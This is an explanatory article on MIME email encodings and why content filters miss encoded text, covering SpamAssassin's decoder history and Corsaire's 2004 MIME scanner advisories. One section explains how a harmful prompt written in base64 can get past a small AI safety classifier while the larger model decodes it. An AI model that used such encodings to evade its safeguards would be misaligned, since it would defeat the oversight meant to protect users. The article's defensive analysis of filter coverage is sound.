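# Encoded Text and Content Filters: From MIME Email to Requests Sent to AI Systems

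## How email encodes text, and what a filter sees

A content filter is a program that inspects messages on their way to a recipient and blocks, sets aside or labels the ones its operators do not want. Spam filters and virus scanners do this for email, and companies that run AI chatbots use similar programs to check users' requests and the chatbots' answers. Both kinds of filter work from the characters they receive, which often differ from the ones the recipient will read. Much email travels in an encoding, a reversible way of writing data in a small set of characters that mail systems carry safely. The recipient's mail program decodes the message before displaying it, so a filter that searches only the raw characters can miss suspect words that the recipient will see.

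Nobody designed these encodings to hide anything. They go back to a limit in the mail system of the 1980s.

### Seven-bit mail

The format of Internet mail dates from 1982, when a standard called RFC 822 defined a message as lines of plain text. (RFC stands for "request for comments", the series in which Internet engineers publish their standards.) Plain text meant US-ASCII, a table that gives each English letter, digit, punctuation mark and control code a number from 0 to 127, which fits in seven binary digits, or bits. Computers store text in bytes of eight bits, so the eighth bit was always zero in ASCII mail, and SMTP, the protocol that passes mail from server to server, was required to carry only the other seven. SMTP also limited lines to 1,000 characters.

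That left out most of the world's writing. In ISO-8859-1, a common table for Western European languages, the letter é has the number 233, which needs the eighth bit. A relay that cleared the bit turned 233 into 105, the number of the letter i, so "café" arrived as "cafi". Pictures and sound were worse off because they can contain any byte. *Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (MIME) Part One* (Freed and Borenstein, 1996) describes how users converted such material into printable ASCII themselves before giving it to the mail program, using uuencode or one of several other incompatible schemes.

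MIME, which first appeared in 1992 and took its lasting form in November 1996, built the conversion into mail programs. Freed and Borenstein's RFC 2045 covers message bodies. It added the Content-Transfer-Encoding header line, which specifies how the receiving program can recover the original bytes. An early version of the text, hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) as *Content Transfer Encoding*, calls this an "invertible mapping".

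### Five labels, two encodings

The header line can take five standard values. Three of them, "7bit", "8bit" and "binary", mean that the sender has not encoded the content, and only indicate what kind of data the mail system should expect. Under "7bit", lines have at most 998 bytes and no byte exceeds 127. "8bit" keeps the line limit but allows bytes above 127. "binary" has neither restriction. A message without this header is treated as "7bit".

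The two transfer encodings that change the text are quoted-printable and base64. Quoted-printable suits text that is mostly English letters, which it leaves unchanged. It writes any other byte as an equals sign followed by two hexadecimal (base-16) digits, so "café" becomes caf=E9 and the equals sign itself becomes =3D. Encoded lines may not exceed 76 characters, so the encoder splits longer ones, sometimes in the middle of a word, and marks each break with an equals sign at the end of the line. The decoder deletes that sign and rejoins the pieces.

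A person can still read most of a quoted-printable message, and a naive keyword filter can still match words in it. But the rules let the encoder write any byte in the equals-sign form, including plain letters, so the word "cat" has eight correct quoted-printable spellings (=63at is one), not counting those that add line breaks. Freed and Borenstein intended this freedom. They require a valid encoded text to decode to exactly one result, but call it "perfectly legal" for several encoded texts to stand for the same original.

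Quoted-printable makes text much longer when few of the bytes are ASCII. A thousand bytes of Russian in an eight-bit character set become nearly three thousand characters. Base64 exists for such text and for files. Its output isn't meant to be readable, and it is about a third longer than the input whatever the content.

Two further rules help people who write filters. Freed and Borenstein strongly discourage new encodings, which keeps the list short, and each message's header identifies the encoding used. They also forbid senders to encode a part that contains other parts. Without that ban, a program might have to decode a message several times to find out what it held. If the receiving program does not recognise the encoding given in the header, it must treat the content as an opaque file, whatever type the sender declared.

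Most mail servers today can carry eight-bit text. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026), a draft that was awaiting publication in November 2026, lists the eight-bit extension to SMTP among the features that every mail server must support and describes MIME's main features as "nearly ubiquitous". The encodings are still needed, because a sending server must not pass eight-bit content to a server that has not announced support for it. According to *SMTP Service Extension for 8-bit MIME Transport* (Klensin, 2011), the extension also does not cover binary content, so a photograph or a PDF sent under it still has to be encoded in base64 or something similar.

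### Encoded-words in the header

Subject lines and senders' names had the same trouble as message bodies, and the label that solves it for a body is no use to them, because they sit in the header themselves. Moore (1996), in *MIME (Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions) Part Three*, also known as RFC 2047, supplied a notation that carries its own label. An encoded-word looks like this:

`=?ISO-8859-1?Q?Andr=E9?=`

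The encoded-word has four parts: the character set (here ISO-8859-1), a letter for the encoding, the encoded text, and the delimiters between and around them. The letter is either B, for base64, or Q, for an encoding similar to quoted-printable in which an underscore stands for a space. A mail reader shows the example as "André". The encoded-word, including its delimiters, may not exceed 75 characters. Moore set the limit partly so that a program reading a header would not have to look far ahead for the closing delimiter.

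Longer text needs several encoded-words in a row, and the mail reader drops the white space between them when it displays them. One of Moore's examples splits a subject line into two encoded-words, which decode to "If you can read this yo" and "u understand the example." A filter that decodes and searches each piece separately will miss the second "you" because it is split between them.

A mail reader splits a header such as From or To into names and addresses before it decodes the encoded-words. A decoded name can therefore contain a comma or an angle bracket that only looks like part of the header's structure. A filter that decodes before splitting can produce a different list of senders or recipients from the one the mail program uses.

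Moore permits encoded-words to contain plain ASCII, which doesn't need encoding, but discourages it. The document's first example encodes the author's own name, which has no accents. A filter cannot treat the notation as a sign of bad intent, because ordinary names such as André also produce it. A filter also cannot assume that all mail readers will show the same thing. When a reader doesn't support the character set, Moore lets it show the raw encoded-word, display the text as best it can, or show a notice instead. A reader may decline to display a malformed encoded-word, but it must still deliver the rest of the message. The document's security section consists of one sentence, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo."

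### Base64 by hand

Base64 has an alphabet of 64 characters: the capital letters for the values 0 to 25, the small letters for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, then + and /. Sixty-four values take six bits. The encoder reads three bytes, which make 24 bits, cuts them into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. For "Cat" the work looks like this:

```
letters      C         a         t
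bytes        01000011  01100001  01110100
regrouped    010000  110110  000101  110100
values       16      54      5       52
base64       Q       2       F       0
```

So "Cat" becomes Q2F0. Now put one letter in front of it:

```
letters      x         C         a         t
bytes        01111000  01000011  01100001  01110100
regrouped    011110  000100  001101  100001  011101  00(0000)
values       30      4       13      33      29      0
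base64       e       E       N       h       d       A       = =
```

"xCat" becomes eENhdA==, which does not contain Q2F0, the encoding of "Cat". The last byte does not fill a group of three, so the encoder adds zero bits to complete the sixth character and two equals signs to complete the block of four. The extra letter shifts every bit of "Cat" eight places to the right, which changes the boundaries between the six-bit groups and therefore the encoded characters. Two extra letters shift the boundaries again, and "xxCat" becomes eHhDYXQ=. A third restores the original boundaries because three bytes fill exactly one block.

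The same grouping determines the size of the result. A thousand bytes make 333 full groups of three, with one byte left over that needs its own block. That makes 334 blocks of four characters, or 1,336 characters. MIME then splits the output into 18 lines of at most 76 characters, and each line break adds two more characters. A filter that saves time by reading only a fixed number of bytes from the start of each message therefore reads about a quarter less of the content when it is in base64.

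### Why a keyword list misses the word

Suppose a filter searches raw messages for forbidden words, including "Cat". It finds no match in eENhdA==, the Base64 encoding of "xCat". It would still find no match there if the operator added Q2F0, the encoding of "Cat" alone, because that string appears only when the word starts at the first byte of a group of three. In ordinary prose, this happens about one time in three.

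Malware analysts can get around this with YARA, a tool for describing suspicious files by the text they contain. It can turn a search phrase into three base64 patterns, one for each starting position. *Base64 modifier in YARA* (wxsBSD, 2019) demonstrates this with the phrase "This program cannot", encoded once on its own, once after one letter A and once after two. The three patterns begin VGhp, RoaX and aGlz, and together they found all three copies. According to the documentation of YARA-X, a rewrite of YARA in the programming language Rust, if a text contains the phrase, its base64 form must contain one of the three patterns.

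The method that provides this guarantee can also match text that doesn't contain the phrase. The characters at the edges of each pattern mix bits of the phrase with bits of the adjacent text, so the tool has to discard them, losing some bits of the first and last letters. As a result, one of the three patterns for "This program cannot" also matches "Dhis program cannow". This hardly matters for a long phrase, but it does for "Cat", because two of the three patterns shrink to three characters, Nhd and DYX. Any given three characters appear by chance about once in every 262,144 positions of random base64. An attached one-megabyte photograph, which is close to random data, encodes to about 1.3 million characters, so each of the two patterns should occur in it about five times even if the word "Cat" isn't in the message. YARA's manual advises against using the method on single letters.

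Capital letters also make matching harder. A plain-text filter usually ignores case, but "cat" encodes to Y2F0 and "CAT" to Q0FU, and YARA does not allow its ignore-case option together with base64. Covering every capitalisation of a three-letter word at every position takes 24 patterns. The character set can also change the bytes before they are encoded.

Line breaks also interfere with the search. A full line of 76 characters encodes 57 bytes, so a word that spans the 57th and 58th bytes is split across two lines. The recipient still sees the whole word, because Freed and Borenstein require decoders to ignore line breaks and every other character outside the base64 alphabet. A filter that looks for an unbroken run of characters will miss the word unless it removes the line breaks first.

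These problems are reasons to decode the message first and search the result, a step that the developers of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, had to add. Decoding solves the problems of position, capitals and line breaks together. But the filter's decoder must behave as the recipient's does, and two careful programmers could apply the rule about stray characters differently. Freed and Borenstein say that decoders must ignore such characters, but in the same passage they say that a stray character other than white space probably means a transmission error, for which a warning or even rejection of the message "might be appropriate".

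*The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the general standard for base64 outside mail, reversed the default by requiring decoders to reject text with stray characters unless another specification, such as MIME, calls for ignoring them. The rule is there for security, because characters that a decoder skips can carry hidden data or make two equivalent strings fail a comparison. A draft revision with the same title (Josefsson, 2025) kept both the rule and the warning.

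The strict rule is sound for a new protocol, but a mail filter that follows it may fail to decode a body that the recipient's mail program can still display. The filter must either be as lenient as the mail program or hold any message it cannot decode, a policy engineers call failing closed.

### Encoding and encryption

Base64 looks like a cipher, and people sometimes mistake it for one. Only someone with the key can reverse encryption, but an encoding has no key, so anyone who knows the published table can reverse it by hand, as in the worked example. In Josefsson's words, base encoding "does not provide any computational confidentiality". He describes users exposing their passwords when they post the log of a network session to get help with some other problem, not realising that a string in it is a password in base64.

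A filter can decode base64 with some computing time, so missing a word encoded that way is an avoidable failure. If the body is encrypted and the filter lacks the key, it can't read the text and can only block the message or let it through. This is uncommon in ordinary email. Mail servers routinely encrypt the connection between them, but Klensin and Murchison note that each server along the way holds the message itself in plain form, and that the vast majority of email does not use the separate systems that encrypt messages from end to end. A filter on a mail server can therefore usually read the message if it decodes the text.

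### A model and the classifier beside it

AI systems also have a reader and a filter. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue and answer text. Its developers train it to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Many developers also run a safety classifier, a separate model or program that checks whether a prompt (the text a user sends) or an answer is harmful. The classifier only returns a verdict or a score, and the software around it blocks the exchange when the score passes a threshold. Because it has to check so many requests, the classifier is often much smaller and cheaper to run than the model that answers them.

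Here the large model corresponds to the mail program and the classifier to the spam filter. Web pages and program code contain a lot of base64, often alongside the plain text, so a capable model learns the correspondence in training and can usually say which animal Q2F0 names. A small classifier trained on few such examples may score the same four characters as harmless gibberish. If a harmful request arrives in that form, the classifier passes it, the large model decodes it, and the only protection left is the large model's training to refuse.

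Filtering prompts is in some ways harder than filtering email. A MIME message has a header that identifies its encoding, and there are only a few standard encodings. A prompt has no such header, and nobody has a complete list of the encodings, ciphers and languages that a given model can read. That list is likely to grow with each new model. A mail program also decodes text in a separate step, whose output a filter could inspect, while a language model may never write out the decoded text. These differences make it hard to achieve coverage equivalence, which requires a scanner to be able to read everything that the program it protects can read.

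Two numbers describe how well any such filter works: recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. If a classifier receives 10,000 prompts in a day, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 90 of the harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. More than half of the 189 prompts it flags are harmless, because harmless prompts are so much more common.

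If 20 of the 100 harmful prompts arrive in base64 and the classifier cannot detect harmful content in base64, it misses all 20. It still catches 90% of the other 80, or 72 prompts, so its recall is 72%. If its developers tested it only on plain text, they will still report 90%.

They could fail closed and flag every prompt that contains base64. Recall would then rise to 92%. But programmers often paste base64 into chatbots, in image data, access tokens and the source of emails. If 300 of the harmless prompts contain some, the filter now flags all 300 and 1% of the remaining 9,600. That makes 396 harmless prompts flagged instead of 99, which raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 4%. A classifier that decoded the base64 and judged the words inside could keep most of the gain in recall and avoid most of the extra false positives, as long as it decoded everything that the model can.

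## SpamAssassin: a spam filter that had to learn to decode

SpamAssassin is a free, open-source spam filter that many mail servers run on incoming messages. Its public bug tracker shows how, between about 2003 and 2005, its developers got it to decode messages reliably before searching them. According to the manual, the program already decoded messages wherever necessary at the start of that period, but users kept finding messages that it had not decoded.

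### Points, thresholds and rule types

SpamAssassin runs hundreds of rules on each message. Each rule looks for one feature and carries a number of points, and the program adds up the points of the rules that match. Rules for features typical of legitimate mail can carry negative points. In version 2.52, the default threshold for spam is 5 points, which the manual calls "quite aggressive". It suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. Some rules use the result of a Bayesian classifier, a statistical program that learns from past mail which words are common in spam.

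The developers set most of the points automatically rather than by hand. Van Dinter's (2004) conference slides, *New and upcoming features in SpamAssassin v3*, describe the learning program they used in 2004, which adjusted the weight of every rule until the totals separated a collection of spam from a collection of legitimate mail. A harmless habit that is rare in the legitimate collection can therefore get a high score.

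A rule's type determines which version of the message it searches. Suppose the body is a short piece of HTML, the markup language of web pages, in base64. The three main types of body rule search these texts:

```
full      RnJlc2ggPGI+YnJlYWQ8L2I+DQp0b2RheQ==

rawbody   Fresh <b>bread</b>
          today

body      Fresh bread today
```

A "full" rule searches the message as it arrived. A "rawbody" rule searches the decoded text, with the HTML tags and line breaks still in it. A "body" rule searches the decoded text with the tags removed and the lines joined, so it is the only one of the three that can find the phrase "bread today" with a plain search.

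Joining the lines is a form of normalisation, which means turning different forms of the same text into one standard form before comparing them. According to SpamAssassin's wiki, the program turns each paragraph into a single line and each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks into one space. It then tests the paragraphs separately, so a pattern that starts in one paragraph and ends in the next will not match. The subject line counts as the first paragraph, which is convenient for rule writers but caused trouble later. Decoding does not change the character set unless the operator turns on conversion. The ü in the German word "fügen" is one byte in ISO-8859-1 and two in UTF-8, so the wiki advises writing rules that accept both.

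These definitions have changed little. In the manual for SpamAssassin 4.0.2, the default threshold is still 5, and body and rawbody rules still work on decoded text.

### Text that the filter did not decode

On 5 October 2003, an administrator reported that a base64-encoded spam message had passed through SpamAssassin 2.55 without the body rules running on the decoded text (London, 2003, *Mimedefang/spamassassin/base64 encoded text*). (MIMEDefang is a program that connects filters such as SpamAssassin to a mail server.) When London forwarded the decoded message through the same system, all the rules worked. The test showed that the rules were sound and that the text had not reached them in readable form, but it didn't show why.

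SpamAssassin bug report 2453, *illegal caracteres in base64 false the decoding and not all the test*, included a spam message whose base64 contained stray characters. Mozilla and Outlook, two common mail programs, decoded the message correctly, but SpamAssassin did not.

The fault was in a function that guessed which stretches of the body were base64 before any decoder ran. When it found whitespace inside encoded text, it classified the text as not encoded, so SpamAssassin never called a decoder and searched the encoded characters instead. A decoder that stopped at the first stray character would have produced the same fault, but the developer who investigated found that both of the decoders SpamAssassin could use correctly ignored the stray spaces and exclamation marks, as MIME requires.

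SpamAssassin also made the opposite mistake of trying to decode text that wasn't encoded. In *Bug 2739*, it tried to decode a row of equals signs that someone had typed as a dividing line in an ordinary message. A developer asked whether the parser, the code that splits a message into its parts, still looked for base64 in parts whose headers declared no encoding. Normally the header declares the encoding, so the parser doesn't need to guess.

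Quoted-printable caused complaints too. In SpamAssassin's *need a clean-text test of all text attachments*, one user wanted to match a phrase in the second text part of a message but found no rule type that searched the decoded text of that part. The user pointed out that the encoder's line breaks make it nearly impossible to write a pattern for the encoded text.

### The new parser

The developers had already decided to write their own MIME decoder. The request for it, *new MIME decoder*, gives practical reasons: they could combine decoding with the tests, avoid reading each message several times, depend less on other people's code, and be more "correct!" about when to decode HTML. In the discussion of bug 2453, a developer explained that the program would split a message into its parts, split any part that contained further parts, and decode each one as necessary.

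Version 3.0.0 came out on 22 September 2004 with this design. The release announcement, which Porter (2004) forwarded to MIMEDefang's users in *ANNOUNCE*, describes a "ground-up rewrite of the MIME parser" that could handle complex messages, including whole emails attached to other emails. Van Dinter said the old parser "did OK, but complex MIME didn't work at all". It read a message in a straight line, while the new one built a tree with a branch for every part. SpamAssassin's *MIME.pm* (2003), the parser's source code, includes a function that decodes a single part from base64 or quoted-printable when needed.

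The rewrite also changed what counted as correct. Van Dinter's slides list "better emulation of common MUA behavior" as a goal (an MUA, or mail user agent, is the program in which people read their mail). They mention an imitation of how Outlook Express recognised HTML, and a plan to "keep finding ways" in which common mail programs depart from the standards. The developers were now considering not only how a message should be read under the standard but also how the recipient's program would read it, which is what coverage equivalence requires. This work has no natural end, because mail programs differ and change with each release.

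The announcement gives no figures for its claim that the rewrite improved accuracy by simulating mail programs more closely. The developers asked the user who had complained about quoted-printable to test 3.0.0, got no answer, and closed the complaint on the assumption that the new version had solved it. There is little outside evidence, but it is mostly favourable. When an administrator worried in September 2005 that base64 spam would make the filters useless, Skoll (2005), in *Spam's in Base64*, replied that SpamAssassin decoded it correctly. According to a bug report passed on by Porter (2006) in *non-standard base64 encoding evades some scanners*, a researcher's late-2006 test with stray characters defeated some virus scanners but not SpamAssassin's development version.

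The rewrite helped some types of rules more than others. Red Hat's *SpamAssassin rawbody multiline rules do not work in base64 encoded e-mail* reports that rawbody rules spanning more than one line still failed on base64 mail in version 3.3.1, several years later.

### The encoding as evidence

A filter can also treat the encoding itself as a sign of spam. In November 2002, an administrator of a Lotus Domino mail server searched for plain text emails sent in base64 and found many spam messages but no genuine ones (Eknuplopoopsi, 2002, *Plain text, base64 encoded spam*; the forum alters its users' names). The administrator wanted the server to reject all such emails. English text never needs base64, so the most likely reason for using it was to get past filters.

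SpamAssassin's 2.5 series already had a rule penalising base64, described in *20 body tests* as "Message text disguised using base-64 encoding", though the same versions sometimes failed to decode it. Some people thought the penalty could replace decoding. On a Python mailing list, one participant in a discussion of another filter, bogofilter, argued that decoding was unnecessary because base64 spam could always be recognised by its headers and other MIME debris. Another doubted that this would last, since spam could just as easily come from the same services as ordinary people's mail. The doubt was reasonable, because such clues work only as long as spammers are careless about them, whereas the decoded text has to contain the sales pitch.

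Rules that check how a message was encoded need the original message, because decoding removes the evidence. According to a comment in SpamAssassin's rules for version 3.1, these tests don't really use the rawbody text, since it "isn't raw enough". Instead, they check the undecoded message parts for things such as extra blank lines in the base64.

The main rule became narrower over time. In a later copy of SpamAssassin's source code, it matches only if a text part is in base64, its header declares either plain ASCII or no character set, and the part isn't marked as an attachment or for inline display. Russian or Japanese text that declares its character set is exempt, since it has a good reason to be in base64. SpamAssassin's *50 scores*, a development copy of the score file, gives the rule 1.741 points, about a third of the threshold, when the Bayesian classifier and network checks are both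 on. With either of them off, the rule is worth 0.001. Rspamd, a newer filter, checks the text itself instead of its declared character set. In July 2019 its developers added a one-point rule, Rspamd's *Add MIME_BASE64_TEXT_BOGUS rule*, for base64 text that contains no eight-bit characters.

### 5.3 points for bad form

Bug 7519, from December 2017, shows both uses of an encoding in one message. Mark London, again the reporter, complained that SpamAssassin had decoded a paragraph of base64 text and then matched a rule for messages containing a single word (London, 2017, *BODY_SINGLE_WORD triggers on base64 encoded text with more than one word*). The developer Bill Cole replied that the message's content-type header was invalid, the header that announces MIME was missing, the message identifier lacked its angle brackets, and some of the base64 lines were about ten times longer than MIME allows.

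Cole agreed that three rules had matched wrongly. But five others had matched correctly: the overlong base64 lines, three header faults (one of them a missing subject), and a Bayesian score. These five added up to 5.3 points, so the message would have counted as spam under the default settings even without the mistakes.

The message failed by a small margin. If the later score file also applied in 2017, the rule about long base64 lines contributed 1.5 points and the Bayesian rule 0.8, which leaves 3.0 for the headers. Without the base64 rule, the total would have been 3.8 and the message would have passed. The Bayesian rule, the only one of the five that judged the words, was the one for a probability of around 50%, which favors neither spam nor legitimate mail. The result therefore depended on the message's form. Nobody in the discussion says whether the message was spam.

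Cole blamed the three wrong matches on the malformed message and argued that misreading a message with no correct reading "is not a bug". Another participant had a simpler explanation for the single-word rule's match. SpamAssassin normally counts the subject as the first line of the body. This message had no subject, so the rule treated the paragraph as the subject and found too little text after it. Cole accepted that this was a known bug. His argument about malformed mail is weak in any case if the aim is to check what the recipient sees, because lenient mail programs display such messages.

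### The cost to legitimate senders

People who send base64 for ordinary reasons have their mail scored closer to the spam threshold, often because of software they did not configure. SpamAssassin's *Bug 4687* records that Outlook 2000 on the Traditional Chinese edition of Windows XP sent mail in base64 by default, which was enough to match the rule for disguised text. SpamAssassin's developers exempted the Chinese character set big5 in January 2007. TYPO3, a system for running websites, encoded all its outgoing mail in base64, and SpamAssassin had a separate rule for Western European text sent that way. After old_brunsand1 complained in *Spamassasin MIME_BASE64_LATIN*, TYPO3's developers added an option to send quoted-printable instead.

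Checks on line length had similar effects. In 2003 exiscan, a scanner for the Exim mail server, flagged 77-character lines from an old webmail program, though the extra character was part of the line ending. Kistner (2003), in *More on exiscan demime facility*, told the user to raise the limit by one. According to SpamAssassin's *Bug 5491*, the filter's rule for long quoted-printable lines matched 6% of the mail it classed as legitimate, including messages from Apple Mail. Those messages still got through, and the later score file gives the rule only 0.001 points.

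Small penalties do most harm when several of them apply to the same habit. SpamAssassin's *Bug 6864* describes a registration message from KEK, a Japanese physics institute, whose sender's name was a base64 encoded-word. The name was "User Support System.", and encoding it unnecessarily added 1.0 point to the spam score. Three more rules added 6.1 points because there was no space between the name and the address, although that space is optional. The remaining rules brought the total down to 6.5, even though the Bayesian classifier put the chance of spam at no more than 1%.

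One developer replied that the missing space was very common in spam from sloppy tools, and asked for the message to be added to the collection of legitimate mail so that future scores would reflect it. The developers later disabled one of the three spacing rules. The penalty for an unnecessarily encoded name has since dropped to 0.001 in SpamAssassin's score file. That change alone would not have helped in the KEK case, because the message would still have scored 5.5 points, which is over the threshold.

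### Filters that users write themselves

Many people also write their own filters in a mail program or a web host's control panel, and these can be far simpler than SpamAssassin. A customer of cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, noticed that a run of spam messages all contained the base64 string IHJpZ2h0IG5v (it decodes to " right no", presumably from "right now"). The customer set up a filter for that string, but it matched nothing. Support staff explained in cPanel's *Global email filter not working with Base64 encoded email* that the mail server skips base64 parts because they might hold an image or a zip file instead of text, so the filter could match neither the words nor their encoded form. The staff recommended SpamAssassin.

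A user of the mail program Thunderbird made a similar complaint in Mozilla's *Message Filters fail to detect string in base64 encoding*. The filters missed strings in base64 messages that the program's preview pane displayed. The reply was that filters have access to the body text but not to the HTML source. This is a separate problem from decoding, since the user was mostly looking for web addresses inside links, which are part of the HTML. A filter that decoded the base64 correctly but then discarded the HTML tags would still miss them. SpamAssassin's developers had met this problem by 2003 and created a separate rule type for web addresses.

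## The 2004 advisories on scanners that misread MIME

The British security consultancy Corsaire tested ten widely used mail-scanning products and found hundreds of ways to get content past them. The tests grew out of a job for a large insurance company. According to SC Media's *Hundreds of products fall through MIME security flaw*, Corsaire was checking how well the company's email systems limited the types of data people could send and recognised malicious content such as viruses.

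*Multiple vendor MIME field multiple occurrence issue* (O'Neal, 2004) gives the fullest timeline. Martin O'Neal, Corsaire's technical director, dates the discovery to 4 August 2003. Corsaire told CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, on 18 August, and the UK government's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC) on 24 October. It reported other groups of faults to NISCC over the winter, including those about transfer-encoding names on 28 January 2004 and those about encoded-words on 19 February. The eight advisories came out on 13 September 2004, and NISCC published its own, 380375/MIME, the same day.

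NISCC had used the time to give test tools to every maker of MIME software it could find, perhaps more than a hundred by O'Neal's recollection. O'Neal later explained on the Bugtraq security mailing list (2004) that publishing the faults product by product would have exposed information about products not yet covered. According to Corsaire's press release, which Help Net Security published as *Corsaire Identify Multiple Vulnerabilities In Core MIME Protocol* (2004), many vendors had "silently released" corrected versions during the year, before the publication date.

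Corsaire and the managers of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws, grouped the faults by type because there were too many to number individually. Two groups directly concern encodings. Others cover repeated header fields (CVE-2003-1014), unexpected white space (CVE-2003-1015), non-standard quotation marks (CVE-2003-1016), missing or doubled separators such as the colon after a field's name (CVE-2004-0052), and comments in header fields (CVE-2004-0162). The eighth advisory covers RFC 2231, a standard for non-English text in values such as attachment names.

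### Encoded names and unfamiliar labels

CVE-2004-0053 is about encoded-words, the RFC 2047 notation for non-ASCII text in headers. Many email gateways, which inspect mail as it enters an organisation, block certain types of attachment, such as programs. O'Neal (2004), in *Multiple vendor MIME RFC2047 encoding issue*, warns that gateways can miss such an attachment when a header field uses an encoding they can't decode.

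The advisory gives no example, but David Wilson of the software company Isode supplied one in the discussion that followed. It concerns the names of attached files, whose endings gateways often use to identify the file type. Wilson (2004) pointed out that RFC 2047 forbids encoded-words in these names, yet some mail software writes them there and some decodes them. Suppose a gateway holds back spreadsheets, and the name budget.xls arrives as an encoded-word. If the gateway follows the standard, it takes the encoded-word literally, finds a name ending in the delimiter ?= instead of .xls, and misses the spreadsheet. The recipient's mail program then decodes the name and displays budget.xls.

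CVE-2004-0051 is about the header line that names the transfer encoding. O'Neal (2004) reports in *Multiple vendor MIME Content-Transfer-Encoding mechanism issue* that mail software used several unofficial schemes (uuencode, mac-binhex40 and yEnc) besides the five standard values. Their labels also varied, with uuencode appearing as "uue", "x-uue", "x-uuencode" and others. A scanner could therefore have a working uuencode decoder and never run it, because the message used a label missing from the scanner's list. SpamAssassin's bug 2453 had the same result for a different reason.

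MIME's rule of treating content with an unknown label as an opaque file is reasonable in a mail program, where the result is that the user can't read that part of the message. But if a scanner follows the same rule and then delivers the message, the recipient's mail program receives uninspected content and may well recognize its label.

### What the scanners did

Both advisories describe parser disagreement, in which two programs read the same message differently. Here the mail program decodes something that the scanner does not. The scanner may work correctly on its own, so its maker can't find the fault without knowing how the recipient's mail program behaves. O'Neal notes that differences in how vendors implement MIME may only make a mail program or browser unreliable, but in a security product they can hide a threat.

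Corsaire saw two broad responses to messages containing an encoding that a product did not know. Some products identified the message as malformed and blocked it, while others failed to interpret the field or the whole message. O'Neal considers blocking correct for a security product but reports that, in a number of scenarios, it was not the common result. The advisories give no breakdown by product, so it is unclear how uncommon blocking was. When a field was repeated, some products obeyed the first copy and ignored the rest, while others obeyed the last.

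The advisories recommend that scanners handle encodings as the standards define them and also handle "common misinterpretations and deliberate corruptions". They ask vendors to keep studying which programs read MIME liberally. Handling common misreadings is harder than blocking whatever a scanner can't interpret, because the scanner has to imitate many mail programs, as SpamAssassin's developers were trying to do, instead of only detecting what it can't interpret. A scanner could do both, decoding what it can and blocking the rest. Whether that is practical depends on how much legitimate mail would be blocked, which the advisories don't estimate.

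### How serious was it?

Corsaire's own figures differ. SC Media quotes it as finding 14 basic problems and 190 ways to exploit them, which together exposed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in ten gateway products. Two days after publication, O'Neal (2004) put the totals at about 200 ways to exploit the problems and more than 800 vulnerabilities.

David Litchfield of NGSSoftware, another security firm, asked how either total fitted the vendors' statements to NISCC. Of the eight vendors that Litchfield (2004) named, only F-Secure and ripMIME admitted to faults. The other six (Apple, Fujitsu, HP, IBM, MessageLabs and Mozilla) said that the test tools had found none. Litchfield thought it looked "a bit like a storm in a teacup". O'Neal replied that Corsaire had not tested most of these vendors' products. Only F-Secure, of the original ten vendors, had made a statement, and Microsoft, whose products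 Corsaire had also tested, had chosen not to.

That answer explains the mismatch, but Corsaire's totals still lack outside confirmation. The public record for the encoded-word fault, CIRCL's *CVE-2004-0053* (2004), lists versions of only three products: F-Secure's Internet Gatekeeper, ripMIME and Clearswift's MAILsweeper.

The general claim has better support. Andreas Marx of AV-Test, a German company that tests antivirus software, described a project that began in April 2002 and had collected 370 malformed emails that several scanners could not handle properly. Marx (2004) reported that the collection had passed 400 by 2004 and that only about a tenth of the examples were publicly known. A researcher who goes by 3APA3A objected that most of Corsaire's techniques were already in a published paper. In *Correction to latest Corsaire advisories*, 3APA3A (2004) credited the RFC 2231 problem to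 Skoll, the author of MIMEDefang. O'Neal replied that Corsaire had not come across the paper during its research and that it covered only a small part of the test cases. The complaint weakens Corsaire's claim to a discovery, but it also means that others had found the same weaknesses independently.

### Block it or rewrite it

Skoll was also the advisories' main critic on Bugtraq. In a reply on 14 September, Skoll (2004) rejected both blocking malformed messages and imitating mail programs. Skoll argued that there are endless ways to malform a message, that trying to foresee how each mail program will read them is "a mug's game", and that blocking every departure from the standard would stop a significant fraction of all email. Skoll proposed instead that the gateway read the message, build a description of its parts, discard the original and write a new, valid message from the description.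 The recipient's program would then have only one way to read it.

This approach normalises the message itself instead of a copy that the scanner searches. Wietse Venema, who wrote the Postfix mail server, had already recommended transforming messages into a form that avoids both ambiguities in the standards and bugs in the programs, because he considered it futile to anticipate every one (Venema, 2002).

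Corsaire (2004) replied with three objections. The first was that a malformed message may have no single correct reading. The old mail standard, RFC 822, lets most fields appear more than once and does not specify what the repetition means. A gateway that rewrites such a message has to choose a reading arbitrarily, and many mail programs would have chosen a different one.

A message might name two transfer encodings, 7bit and base64, and have Q2F0 as its body. A mail program that follows the 7bit line shows those four characters, while one that follows the base64 line shows "Cat". A rewriting gateway keeps one line and deletes the other. The choice is arbitrary, as Corsaire says, and it may spoil the message. If the gateway keeps 7bit, a recipient who should have seen "Cat" gets Q2F0. But even if the gateway keeps the line the sender didn't intend, no hidden text gets through, provided the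 mail program follows that line and so reads the body as the gateway did. Skoll made much the same reply: "As long as you pick something unambiguous, you will be OK."

Corsaire's second objection is harder to answer. Rewriting protects the recipient only if the gateway recognises everything that the mail program will interpret. Skoll insisted that a rewriting gateway never passes anything on untouched, but when the gateway treats a body as plain text, it copies the same characters into the new message, and the mail program can still interpret them. Before MIME existed, for example, people used uuencode to put files into the text of a message. A gateway that doesn't recognise uuencode can produce a valid MIME message that still contains the encoded file, and a mail program that does recognise it will offer the file to the recipient.

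The third objection was that the gateway's own code may contain mistakes. Corsaire granted that this applies to any security product, so it counts against blocking too. Skoll thought it counted more against blocking, because writing an unambiguous message is far simpler than working out whether someone else's message is ambiguous. O'Neal agreed that it is simpler but disagreed with Skoll's conclusion.

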